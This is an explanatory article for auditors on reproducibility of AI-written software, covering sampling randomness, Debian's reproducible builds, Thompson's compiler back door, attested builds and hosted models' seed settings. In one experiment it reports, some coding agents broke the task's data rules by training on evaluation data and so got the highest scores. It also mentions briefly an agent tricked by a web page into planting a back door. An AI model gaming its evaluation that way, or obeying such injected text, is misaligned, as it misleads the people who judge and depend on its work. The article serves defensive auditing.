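# Determinism and reproducibility in AI-generated software, and what they give an auditor

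## What repeatability means when a model writes the code

A process is deterministic if the same input in the same environment always gives the same output. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, come close to this. Much of software auditing depends on determinism, because an auditor repeats a step and checks that the result matches. Large language models are normally not deterministic, and someone who asks a model twice for the same program usually gets two different programs. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the correctness, test outputs, syntax and structure of generated code varied significantly between requests with the same instruction.

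How much this should concern an auditor depends on which step they want to repeat, because repeatability means something different at each step a program goes through before it reaches its users.

### From intent to prompt

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) uses a small example of a payment service that handles IBANs, the account numbers used in international transfers. A team gives a coding agent a one-line requirement that the service must reject an invalid IBAN with the web error code 422. A coding agent is a model that writes software over many steps with tools such as a shell, an editor and tests. Suppose the team works in Rust, a compiled language.

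The chain starts with what the team wants. Repeatability here would mean getting the same answer each time to every question about how the program should behave. This rarely holds in full, because nobody has thought of every question. Mandl et al. point out that the requirement and its tests may leave open whether the check should accept an IBAN typed in lowercase, so that one version accepts it, another refuses it, and both pass the tests.

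The prompt is easier to check because it is text, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) shows whether two copies are identical. Knowing the whole input is harder. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, found that Google's Antigravity agent adds its own prompt, which the user neither sees nor controls. Agents also read their own earlier output, test results and web pages while they work. In *Preferred form of modification*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, excors (2026) describes coding assistants as several model sessions mixed with tools and user replies in one feedback loop. The prompt in the team's repository may therefore be a small part of what the model worked from.

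### Sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Lowering it shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, while raising it makes the probabilities more even. Sampling means drawing one token at random with these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process for the next token. The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that determines its entire sequence from one starting number, the seed.

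Say the agent has just written `iban.` and three continuations are possible: `trim`, which strips spaces from the ends, `to_uppercase`, and `replace`, which could remove the spaces inside. (Real vocabularies run to many thousands of tokens, and a name may take more than one.) With scores of 2, 1 and 0 the formula gives:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `trim` | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
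| `to_uppercase` | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| `replace` | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

To draw a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the generator's next number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 selects `trim`. A draw of 0.80 selects `to_uppercase`, and the payment service then probably accepts lowercase IBANs, although nobody decided that it should. At temperature 0.5, the same draw of 0.80 selects `trim`. A seed therefore fixes only the numbers drawn. If the temperature changes, or the scores move even slightly, the same numbers can select different tokens. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead.

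Small chances of divergence accumulate over a whole file. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each of 300 steps, a run has only about a 5% chance of producing it every time.

Repeating this link means getting the same tokens. This is possible in principle because, as excors notes, the scores come from a deterministic computation and the seed determines the rest. In practice, the output of hosted models often varies even at temperature zero, because the scores shift slightly depending on how the server processes requests. Some vendors have also withdrawn the sampling controls. Mehta reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any non-default setting.

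The code can vary widely between runs. In seven of Mehta's runs, Opus 4.6 built the same web application, a shared board for team meetings, from one detailed specification under identical settings. The source code ranged from 792 to 1,319 lines, and the hand-written styling code from 41 to 626. Scores on a 42-point test of the application's features stayed between 38 and 42. Some of this variation is expected, because a model's probability is spread over many programs that differ in text but behave alike, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) calls "program aliasing". Two programs are functionally equivalent if they behave the same on every input that matters.

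### From source file to running program

Giving an agent the same task again can produce a different program, but running a saved program again gives nearly the same result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured both effects in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They had agents improve a program that predicts airline delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. They scored each result by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. For the median pairing, the scores of runs that followed the task's data rules had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Rerunning a delivered file from scratch reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of that standard deviation.

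The compiler turns the saved source into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer executes. Here "the same again" means a binary that is identical to the earlier one, bit for bit. Accidental differences are common, and *Nondeterminism's not the problem* (isaacvando.pages.dev) acknowledges that variation gets into compilers very easily. Programmers can make the binaries match with deliberate work, and they call the result a reproducible build.

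The last case is the running program, which is repeatable if it gives the same response to the same request. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a blog post by a defender of model-written code, lists things that already vary in ordinary software: thread order, memory clean-up, caches and library versions. Little of this affects an IBAN check, which reads a string and returns the same verdict for the same string unless someone changes a library it depends on.

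### Determinism, predictability and correctness

People often call a model "nondeterministic" when they mean that it is unpredictable or wrong. A model is deterministic if repeating the same input always produces the same output. It is predictable if someone could foresee how a small change to the input would affect the output. Its output is correct if it matches what the person asked for. These terms are not used consistently. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and puts sensitivity to rewording under "robustness".

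*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that separates predictability from the other two. The task was to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The right method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path through the network. Given the full problem text, the model wrote a program that subtracted the longest single road instead and returned 14 where the right answer was 11. The researchers then deleted one line, which said only that no road is longer than a billion units, and the model wrote the correct program. Nobody would have foreseen that deleting this line would fix the error. Fixing the seed would not have helped, because each wording would then always produce the same program, and one of the two programs would still be wrong. Nor could anyone have predicted the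 model's response to a similar prompt from its correct response to the shorter one.

Such flips can hide in averages. On the set of competition problems this one came from, Akli and colleagues found that altered prompts repaired almost exactly as many programs as they broke, so the overall score barely moved. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, propose a measure for the single prompt. For a prompt $t$ and a model $M$ they take the distance to the nearest rewording $x$ on which the model fails:

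$$\Delta(t, M) = \min_x \{\, \|x, t\| : M \text{ fails on } x \,\}$$

A small value means that a synonym or two can be enough. The models tested are old (Codex and Llama 2 among them), so the values are weak evidence about current systems. Robustness was lower for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading, and that pattern is more likely to last than the values themselves.

A compiler can be predictable without being deterministic. The isaacvando.pages.dev post describes a hypothetical compiler that randomly chooses which processor register holds each value. Every compilation gives a different binary, but the program still does what its source specifies, and a programmer who changes "less than" to "at most" knows how its behavior will change. Predictable code can still be wrong. If someone types 400 into the payment service where the requirement specifies 422, the service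 will predictably return the wrong error code.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, offers a two-line test for output that is repeatable but wrong. Three leading models, asked to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python, all answered `n + 1`. Adding one to the largest integer is undefined in C, so anything may happen, whereas in Python the number just grows. This is weaker evidence of an error than it looks, because the two versions agree on every input for which C defines a result. The translation is wrong only if the surrounding program relied on what a particular compiler did at the limit, such as wrapping round to a negative number. In that case all three models made the same mistake, and asking again would not have exposed it.

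In Mehta's tests, six runs of Opus 4.7 at its higher effort setting produced six different programs, ranging from 1,048 to 1,496 lines of source. All six scored 42 out of 42, so they were correct as far as a person testing 14 features could tell.

### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor who receives the payment service can ask four separate things about it:

1. Does this binary come from this source?
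2. Did the named model and prompt produce this source?
3. Does the source do what the team asked for?
4. How would the producer behave if someone asked again?

To check that a binary comes from its source, the auditor compiles the source again and compares hashes. This check involves the compiler but no model.

Running the model again is the obvious way to check where source code came from, but it is the step least likely to give the same result. A record can be used instead. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) logs the model, temperature and seed of each run, along with hashes of every prompt and response. Its makers rely on this log and do not promise bit-exact output, because the companies that host the models do not guarantee it. The tool's description does not mention that hashes can show that a text matches its log entry but not that the entry was honest.

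Tests, review or proof, applied to the file as it stands, can show whether the source does what the team asked. Mandl and colleagues set seven conditions before the agent starts and keep them outside its control, including that the acceptance tests pass, no unapproved library is added, and changes stay inside one directory. In their three hypothetical runs, two produce different code and pass. The third fails because it uses an unapproved library, though it may work equally well. Without repeating the model run, an auditor can later reconstruct why a change was accepted. But the audit can only be as good as the conditions, and none of the seven would catch the lowercase IBAN.

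For the question about asking again, unlike the others, the variation is the evidence, and a fixed seed would remove it. In the airline experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. An auditor who replayed one run perfectly would most likely have seen an agent follow the rules. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (2025), the software writer Martin Fowler advises asking a model more than once because differences between the answers are informative. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues estimate how likely a program is to be wrong from how often programs generated for the same task disagree.

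### The dispute over regeneration

Some engineers hold that nobody can fully audit code that nobody can regenerate identically. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that a business needs a reliable statement of what its software does, and that a description cannot be that statement if it yields a different program each time. Fowler, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, contrasts LLMs with Fortran, where he could compile a function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs". Prompts stored in a repository do not give that assurance. On this view, reading the prompt tells an auditor little about the next version built from it.

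Generated code is a fixed file once someone has saved it, and an auditor can read, test and compile it like any other. A model may write different code on a second run, but human programmers could not write the same program twice either. *llm assisted coding is not deterministic does it matter* (2026) argues that development was never deterministic for the person who needs the software, and that users care whether the finished program sorts their numbers, not whether a second attempt would have had the same text. The isaacvando.pages.dev post goes further, calling determinism irrelevant. It argues that compiler output is trustworthy because programming languages have defined meanings, which prompts lack.

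Which side is right depends largely on what the team keeps. If it keeps the source file and edits that, an auditor can check the file without running the model again, as the defenders say. The critics are right when the team keeps only the prompt and generates the code afresh for each release, because every release is then a new program and the old audit does not carry over. The comparison with human programmers also fails in that case, since firms do not have their staff rewrite a payment service from the requirements every month.

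According to *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), regulators of medicines and medical devices repeatedly require that someone be able to check a recorded result, but they do not require a rerun to match it byte for byte. The exception is a consultation draft of an annex to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, which covers only "models with a deterministic output" and excludes language models from critical uses. Its drafting group has since discussed allowing generative models where the risk allows.

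## Reproducible builds in Debian: matching a program to its source

Most people run binaries that somebody else compiled, and whoever controls the compiling machine can add instructions that are not in the source. In 2020 attackers did this to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and the company shipped the altered program with its genuine signature. *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a smaller case from 2018, in which someone hijacked the account behind ssh-decorate, a popular Python package, and uploaded a version that collected users' login credentials.

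The usual defense is to compile the source again on a machine the attacker does not control and compare the two results. Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages, has been preparing for this check since 2013, and since May 2026 it has held back most new packages that fail it.

### Thompson's attack and diverse double-compiling

The comparison assumes an honest compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained what can happen without one in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The attack takes four steps:

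1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. They test whether the compiler is working on `login`, the program that checks passwords, and if so they make the compiled `login` accept a secret password as well as the real one.
2. The attacker adds another test, which looks for the source code of the compiler itself. When it matches, both tests go into the output.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source with the ordinary compiler and installs the result as the new official compiler.
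4. The attacker deletes the added lines from the source.

The source code of `login` and the compiler is now clean. But people normally compile each new version of a compiler with the old one, and the old binary inserts both tests into the new one. (This requires code that can reproduce its own text. Thompson began the lecture with a short program that prints itself.) Rebuilding does not expose the attack either, because two people who compile `login` with copies of this compiler get identical binaries with the same back door.

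In 2005 David Wheeler published a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling, and in 2009 he gave a formal proof of it in his dissertation. It needs a second, unrelated compiler. Write $C(B, s)$ for the file that results when the compiler binary $B$ compiles the source $s$. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $S$ its published source and $T$ the second compiler. The auditor first confirms that $A$ reproduces itself, so that $C(A, S) = A$, and then computes

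$$X = C(T, S), \qquad Y = C(X, S)$$

and compares $Y$ with $A$. The intermediate file $X$ will look nothing like $A$, because different compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source. If $A$ is honest, however, $X$ and $A$ are both translations of $S$ and behave alike. Given the same input they must produce the same output, so $Y$ equals $A$ bit for bit. If $A$ contains Thompson's tests, $Y$ lacks them and the hashes differ.

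The second compiler can have faults, as long as it translates $S$ correctly and contains no trap that reacts to $S$. An attacker would therefore need to have prepared both compilers. The suspect compiler has to be deterministic. The hypothetical compiler from the previous section, which picks registers at random, would fail the test even though it translates every program correctly. The auditor also relies on the operating system and the comparison tool. A match shows only that $A$ comes from $S$, so someone still has to read $S$. Wheeler's dissertation reports a match for GCC, which Debian uses to compile much of its software, with Intel's compiler as $T$.

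### How Debian checks a package

When one of Debian's build machines compiles a package, it also writes a `.buildinfo` file. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), this file records the exact version of every build dependency, the processor architecture and the build flags. Anyone checking the package starts with this file.

Debian runs its own checks on reproduce.debian.net. Levsen (2026), one of the people behind the service, lists its tools in the talk *reproduce.debian.net*. A program called rebuilderd goes through the published archive and passes each package to debrebuild. Further tools fetch the old versions of the compiler and libraries, install them in a minimal fresh system and run the build there. If the new package has the same hash as the official one, the official build machine added nothing of its own, unless someone tampered with both builds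 in the same way.

If the hashes differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both packages layer by layer until it finds the difference. For example, a file inside an archive may have a timestamp from Tuesday in one package and from Wednesday in the other.

The rebuild installs the same compiler package as the original build, since the `.buildinfo` file lists it. If that compiler contained Thompson's tests, every rebuild would still match the original. Debian's check can therefore detect tampering on the build machine, but detecting a compromised compiler package would require diverse double-compiling.

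Relying on a single rebuilder also moves the user's trust from one organization to another. Levsen counted five or six installations of rebuilderd for Debian. He asked the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and requested that they set up more.

The project also runs a stress test, which builds each package twice and varies conditions such as the time zone, user name and file order between builds. Its results can differ a lot from those of real rebuilds. Benedetti and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which independent builders could reproduce only about 30% of the packages that Debian had published, although more than 95% passed the stress test. Gevers (2026), writing for Debian's release team, argued that rebuilding from the `.buildinfo` file is the test that matters to users because it checks the binaries they install, while conceding that some people call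 it the "easy" test.

### Why two builds differ

In Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24% of packages came out identical. Four months later, after repairs to the common packaging tools, the figure was 67%. Edge (2015), in *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds*, reported more than 80%, and the stress test now gives about 96% for trixie, the release that came out in 2025. The later gains came slowly, from patches to one package after another. Most of them dealt with a few recurring causes:

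| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Tools write the current time into files and archives | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable holding a fixed date that tools use instead of the clock |
| Paths | Debugging data records the build directory, such as `/home/alice/project` | Remove or replace the start of the path, or build in the same directory |
| File order | The operating system lists a folder's files in no guaranteed order, and archives keep that order | Sort the list first |
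| Locale | Language settings change how tools sort and encode text | Use one fixed locale for every build |
| File permissions | Archives record the builder's default permissions | Write fixed permissions |

Support for the date variable is voluntary, and a tool that ignores it still writes the current time. A single source of variation is enough to change the hash.

Timestamps are the main cause of unreproducible builds where nobody has dealt with them yet, but they matter less elsewhere. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) attributes only about 15% of reproducibility failures in Nix to embedded dates. Nix is a package system that isolates each build and already sets a fixed date for the tools that accept one, which probably explains the low share. Between 69% and 91% of Nix packages were reproducible from 2017 to 2023.

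### Six package ecosystems

Most programs, including those that models write, also use packages from the public collections for their programming language. Benedetti and colleagues randomly sampled 4,000 packages from each of six such collections. They took the latest source of each package from its repository and built it repeatedly on one machine, changing conditions such as the time, locale, file order or default permissions. A package counted as reproducible if none of these changes altered the result.

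| Ecosystem | Unchanged | With build settings corrected | With patched tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (Rust) | 100% | | |
| npm (JavaScript) | 100% | | |
| PyPI (Python) | 12.2% | | 98% |
| Maven (Java) | 2.1% | 92.6% | |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Go, the sixth, distributes its packages as references to a source repository, so there was no package file to compare.

These large gaps come mostly from the build tools, not the packages. Cargo and npm write fixed values into the archive where other tools write the current time, as do the build tools used for about 12% of the Python packages. After the researchers changed settings or patched the tools, nearly all the packages matched, without any work by the package authors. Most of those that still didn't match run their own code during the build, such as a Ruby package that computes its version number from the clock.

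The study compared the researchers' own builds only with each other, not with the files that users download. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) made that comparison for Python. It began with 12,180 popular releases and excluded those with compiled components. One rebuilding tool produced a package for 68.0% of the rest, but only 15.4% of these rebuilds were identical to the published files. The other tool produced a package for 56.5%, and only 19.1% of its rebuilds were identical. The Python figure of 98% is therefore what better tools could achieve, and an auditor today can expect far less. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) confirms that Python's package collection still had no defined procedure for reproducible builds in August 2026.

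Dietrich and White also tried a looser comparison, which applies explicit rules to ignore harmless differences between two packages. It accepted 60.2% of rebuilds from equivalent source for one tool and 78.9% for the other. The looser comparison accepts many useful rebuilds that a hash comparison would reject, but the auditor has to trust its rules, while comparing hashes requires no such rules.

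Rebuilds also become harder with time. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across operating systems, summarizes a study of F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. The researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. An auditor who may need to repeat the check in five years should keep copies of the dependencies as well as the source.

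### The rule of May 2026

Debian prepares each stable release in a collection of packages called testing. On 9 May 2026, its release team configured the software that admits packages to testing so that it blocks new packages that reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce and updates that make a previously reproducible package unreproducible. The announcement, *bits from the release team*, says that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The next stable release, forky, will be the first under this rule and is expected in mid-2027, according to Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

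The rule is less strict than the announcement suggests. Packages already in testing that have never been reproducible may stay, and Debian does not yet treat this as a release-blocking bug. Maintainers can request exceptions, and the release team can ignore results from particular processor architectures. Levsen wrote in his slides that reaching 100% reproducibility "is a political decision and nothing technical." He expects the rule to be applied leniently for forky and suggested aiming for zero unreproducible packages in the release after it.

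On the day the rule took effect, Levsen gave these rates for forky:

| Packages for | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any architecture | 98.3% | 419 |
| amd64 (most PCs and servers) | 97.2% | 512 |
| arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| riscv64 | 91.6% | 338 |
| ppc64el | 91.1% | 531 |

Five days later, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) gave almost the same figure for packages that run on any architecture, of which 23,371 were reproduced and 414 were not. Under the harsher stress test, Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of packages as reproducible for forky on amd64.

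An auditor usually cares about one machine, not the whole archive. Debian has a program, debian-repro-status, that looks up whether each package installed on a computer is reproducible. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. The auditor would have to judge those 60 by other means.

### The xz back door

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a back door in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers.

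Benedetti and colleagues explain why Debian's rebuilds had not found the xz back door. The malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as a damaged archive for testing how xz handles bad input. It did nothing without build instructions that came only with the release tarball, the bundle of source files that the maintainers published for each version. Debian's rebuilders used this tarball as their source, so the back door was part of the program they were trying to reproduce, and any faithful rebuild would include it.

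A build from the repository would have produced a different library, so it helps to check that a release matches its repository. This is hard because tarballs routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks. It can also be hard to find the right version to compare. Reproducible Builds summarizes a study of 2,984 Python packages in which version labels failed to identify the matching state of the repository in about 15% of cases. The check would not detect a back door that an attacker put entirely in the repository, so a reviewer would have to notice it there.

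### Rebuilding what a model wrote

*Debian and the sirens* (joey, 2026) records that Debian's members voted in 2026 to allow language models in the project's development. The rebuild check works the same way for code written with a model, since it never runs the model.

For the Rust payment service from the previous section, a matching hash would show that the binary was built from its source, but it would not answer the auditor's other three questions. If the agent had been tricked by a web page into adding a back door, the rebuild would reproduce the back door exactly, as with xz.

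Generated code can also make the check fail. A Rust project can include a build script, which can run any code during compilation. If the agent writes one that records the build time in the program, the hashes will never match. The team can find this out before release by building the service twice under different conditions.

The rebuilder also needs to know everything the program depends on, and agents do not always supply this. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, which produced 300 projects. Each prompt asked for complete code and all dependencies with their versions, and told the agent to make the project "100% reproducible". The researchers then tried to run each project on a freshly reset Linux machine, installing only what the agent had listed. Without any repairs,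 205 of the 300 ran:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| All | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

Only 10 of the 95 failures came from a missing dependency, despite the paper's emphasis on dependencies. Fifty came from bugs in the code, such as wrong file locations, and another 16 projects were too malformed to try. An agent that tests its project on a clean machine before delivering it would catch most of these failures, and Vangala and colleagues recommend training models to do this. The agents used models from 2025, including Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The test was also easier to pass than a rebuild check, since a project only had to run and nobody compared hashes.

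The gap between declared and actual dependencies is more likely to last. In one machine-learning project, the agent listed three packages and omitted a fourth that its code imported, while the running program loaded 52. The paper gives an average expansion of 13.5 times, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's figures for each language conflict. The multipliers are 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java in one place, and 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5 in another.

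Some gap is normal, because human programmers also list only the packages they use directly and let the package manager find the rest. But the package manager may install newer versions next month, and the same source then produces a different program, which is a problem for an auditor. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, direct or indirect, much as the `.buildinfo` file does for Debian. An auditor should ask for a lock file whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

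### Proofs and secure hardware in place of a rebuild

Two newer methods let an auditor connect a binary to its source without repeating the build. In the first, the producer runs the compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that generates a mathematical proof of what it has run. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, built a prototype that works as follows:

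1. The producer and the auditor agree on a compiler binary and record its hash.
2. The producer compiles the source inside the virtual machine, which logs every instruction and every access to memory, encodes the log as a system of equations and computes a short proof that the equations hold.
3. The auditor receives the proof together with the compiler's output and a hash of the source. A checking program confirms that this compiler, given this source, produced this output.

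The prototype handled 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 source files from two cryptography libraries. When the researchers swapped the compiler, altered the source or the output, or reused an old proof for another file, the check failed every time, as it should.

Producing a proof raised the median compilation time for the random programs from 0.009 seconds to 79 seconds, a factor of more than 8,000. The slowest compilation took over 16 minutes. Proofs for the largest programs exceeded 100 megabytes, although the largest source file was only 83 kilobytes. Checking a proof took about 50 seconds, long enough for an auditor with the same compiler to compile a typical file more than 5,000 times. At present the method only makes sense for someone who cannot recreate the build environment.

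The proof also covers less than a full build. The compiler was ChibiCC, a teaching project of about 10,000 lines, and the researchers chose library files that it could handle. The proof ends at assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions that other tools still have to turn into a binary. Thompson's attack also remains possible. Ron and Monperrus prefer that both sides accept one compiler binary, to avoid the endless question of what compiled the compiler. If that binary contains Thompson's tests, it will produce valid proofs for programs with a back door.

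The second method is an attested build, which runs in secure hardware. Some processors can isolate a program even from the machine's owner and sign a statement of what they ran. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes Kettle, an attested build system by André Arko and Amean Asad. Kettle builds the software inside an isolated virtual machine and records the source version, dependencies, tools and output hashes. The processor then signs a hash of that record. The auditor checks the signature and does not need to compile anything. The producer can also keep the source secret from the company that runs the machine.

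This takes far less computing time than a mathematical proof. *Attestable builds*, a 2025 paper by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, describes a similar system that added about 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds take 14% longer. It could compile projects as large as the Clang compiler without changing them. But the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key would let an attacker produce convincing false records. Kettle also still depends on one reproducible build, that of its virtual machine's image. The processor's statement identifies the virtual machine only by a hash, and outsiders find out what the hash stands for by rebuilding the image.

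## Fixed random seeds on hosted models

To check directly which model wrote a binary's source, an auditor has to run the model again, because rebuilding the binary does not show this. Most teams use models that run on the provider's servers, so they control only the settings the provider offers. In November 2023 OpenAI added a setting that lets users fix the random seed, which seemed designed for this purpose.

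### The seed and the fingerprint

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explains how to request repeatable outputs. The user sends a seed, a whole number such as 12345, with the request. To get the same answer again, they send the same seed, prompt and settings. Each response includes a `system_fingerprint`, a short code such as `fp_772e8125bb` that identifies the model weights, infrastructure and configuration behind it. OpenAI expected to change its servers' numerical configuration a few times a year. If the fingerprint has changed, an old output may no longer repeat, and the user cannot restore the old configuration by sending the old fingerprint.

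OpenAI promised only a "best effort". It said there was a "small" chance that responses would differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, but its own demonstration showed more variation than that suggests. It asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with seed 123 and temperature zero. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but there were four different texts. Two of these texts were identical up to the word "as" in the third sentence, after which one continued with "scientists and engineers" and the other with "NASA".

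OpenAI concluded that the seed made the results much more consistent, because five earlier runs without a seed had differed more. But the earlier runs used a temperature of 0.7, while the seeded runs used zero. At temperature zero the software draws nothing at random, so the seed has almost no effect. The lower temperature probably explains most of the improvement.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* compares stories about the origin of the universe generated with and without a seed, differing only in the seed, at a temperature of 0.7. The three stories without a seed diverged within their first sentence. With a seed, two of three were identical up to the limit of 50 tokens, and the other diverged in its third sentence. The seed evidently helped, but Microsoft describes some variation as "not uncommon"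 even when the seed and fingerprint match. It also says that longer outputs generally repeat less well, and most programs are much longer than 50 tokens.

### How one draw can select two different tokens

The IBAN check from the first section shows how a rerun can fail to reproduce the original output even when the seed repeats every random number. The agent is sampling at temperature 1 and has written `iban.`, and the next number from the seeded generator is 0.6652405. As before, `trim` covers the range from 0 up to its probability.

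| | `trim` | `to_uppercase` | `replace` | Token selected by 0.6652405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.665241 | 0.244728 | 0.090031 | `trim` |
| Rerun | 0.665240 | 0.244729 | 0.090031 | `to_uppercase` |

In the rerun, the seed produces the same draw, but the probability of `trim` is lower by one millionth, so the draw falls just past the end of the range for `trim`. The probability changed because of the server's arithmetic, which the next section explains.

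The original program now contains this line:

```rust
let iban = iban.trim();
```

The rerun contains this one:

```rust
let iban = iban.to_uppercase();
```

The model computes the probabilities for each token from all the text before it. After this line the two runs have different text, so their probabilities differ and the same random numbers can select different tokens. Later lines may also need different code to do the same job, because in Rust `trim` returns a view of the existing text, while `to_uppercase` creates a new string.

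At temperature zero, the model selects the most probable token instead of sampling, but a small numerical difference between runs can still change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.400001 and 0.400000, a shift of two millionths can reverse their order.

With a shift of one millionth, a draw lands in the gap about once in a million tokens, so a program of 10,000 tokens would have about a 1% chance of diverging somewhere. If the shifts were a thousand times as large, divergence would be almost certain. Coding agents are more exposed than single requests because one changed token in an early file alters the input to every later step.

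### What the providers accept in 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older programming interface, has since marked both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that they still exist but developers should stop relying on them. The page also warns that support for settings differs between models. However, as late as June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommended the seed for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

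OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported finding no way to set a seed in Responses. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through Responses. Coding agents depend on tools, so an agent built on one of these models has no seed to set.

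Users also mostly cannot control the temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove it, along with `top_p`, unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". (`top_p` restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.) GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so users cannot change their temperature at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but users must turn off the model's reasoning to control the temperature.

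Anthropic removed these controls from its main models in April 2026, beginning with Claude Opus 4.7. It says that this model and later ones return an error for any non-default value of temperature, `top_p` or `top_k` (which limits the draw to a fixed number of tokens). This confirms what Mehta found in testing. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three, so the restriction still applies to the newest models. Auditors may have lost little from the change, because a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the earlier models, according to Anthropic.

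Some of Google's models do take a seed, but again only on a best-effort basis, according to the documentation of LangChain, a programming library for building software on language models.

A rejected setting produces an error that the developer will notice. A company that resells access to many providers' models may instead accept the same request and ignore the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, `top_p` and `top_k` as "ignored" for that model, so a request with a temperature of zero goes through without an error. An auditor who finds "temperature 0" in a log should check whether the model used that setting.

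### Retired models

A rerun also requires the original model, and providers regularly withdraw old models. OpenAI launched the seed parameter on two models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the last day for the GPT-3.5 Turbo version used in the Mars demonstration. It lists the other model, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, under both March and October 2026. All three dates have passed, so nobody can rerun OpenAI's Mars example through its standard service.

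Recent versions are lasting less long:

| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 28 September 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
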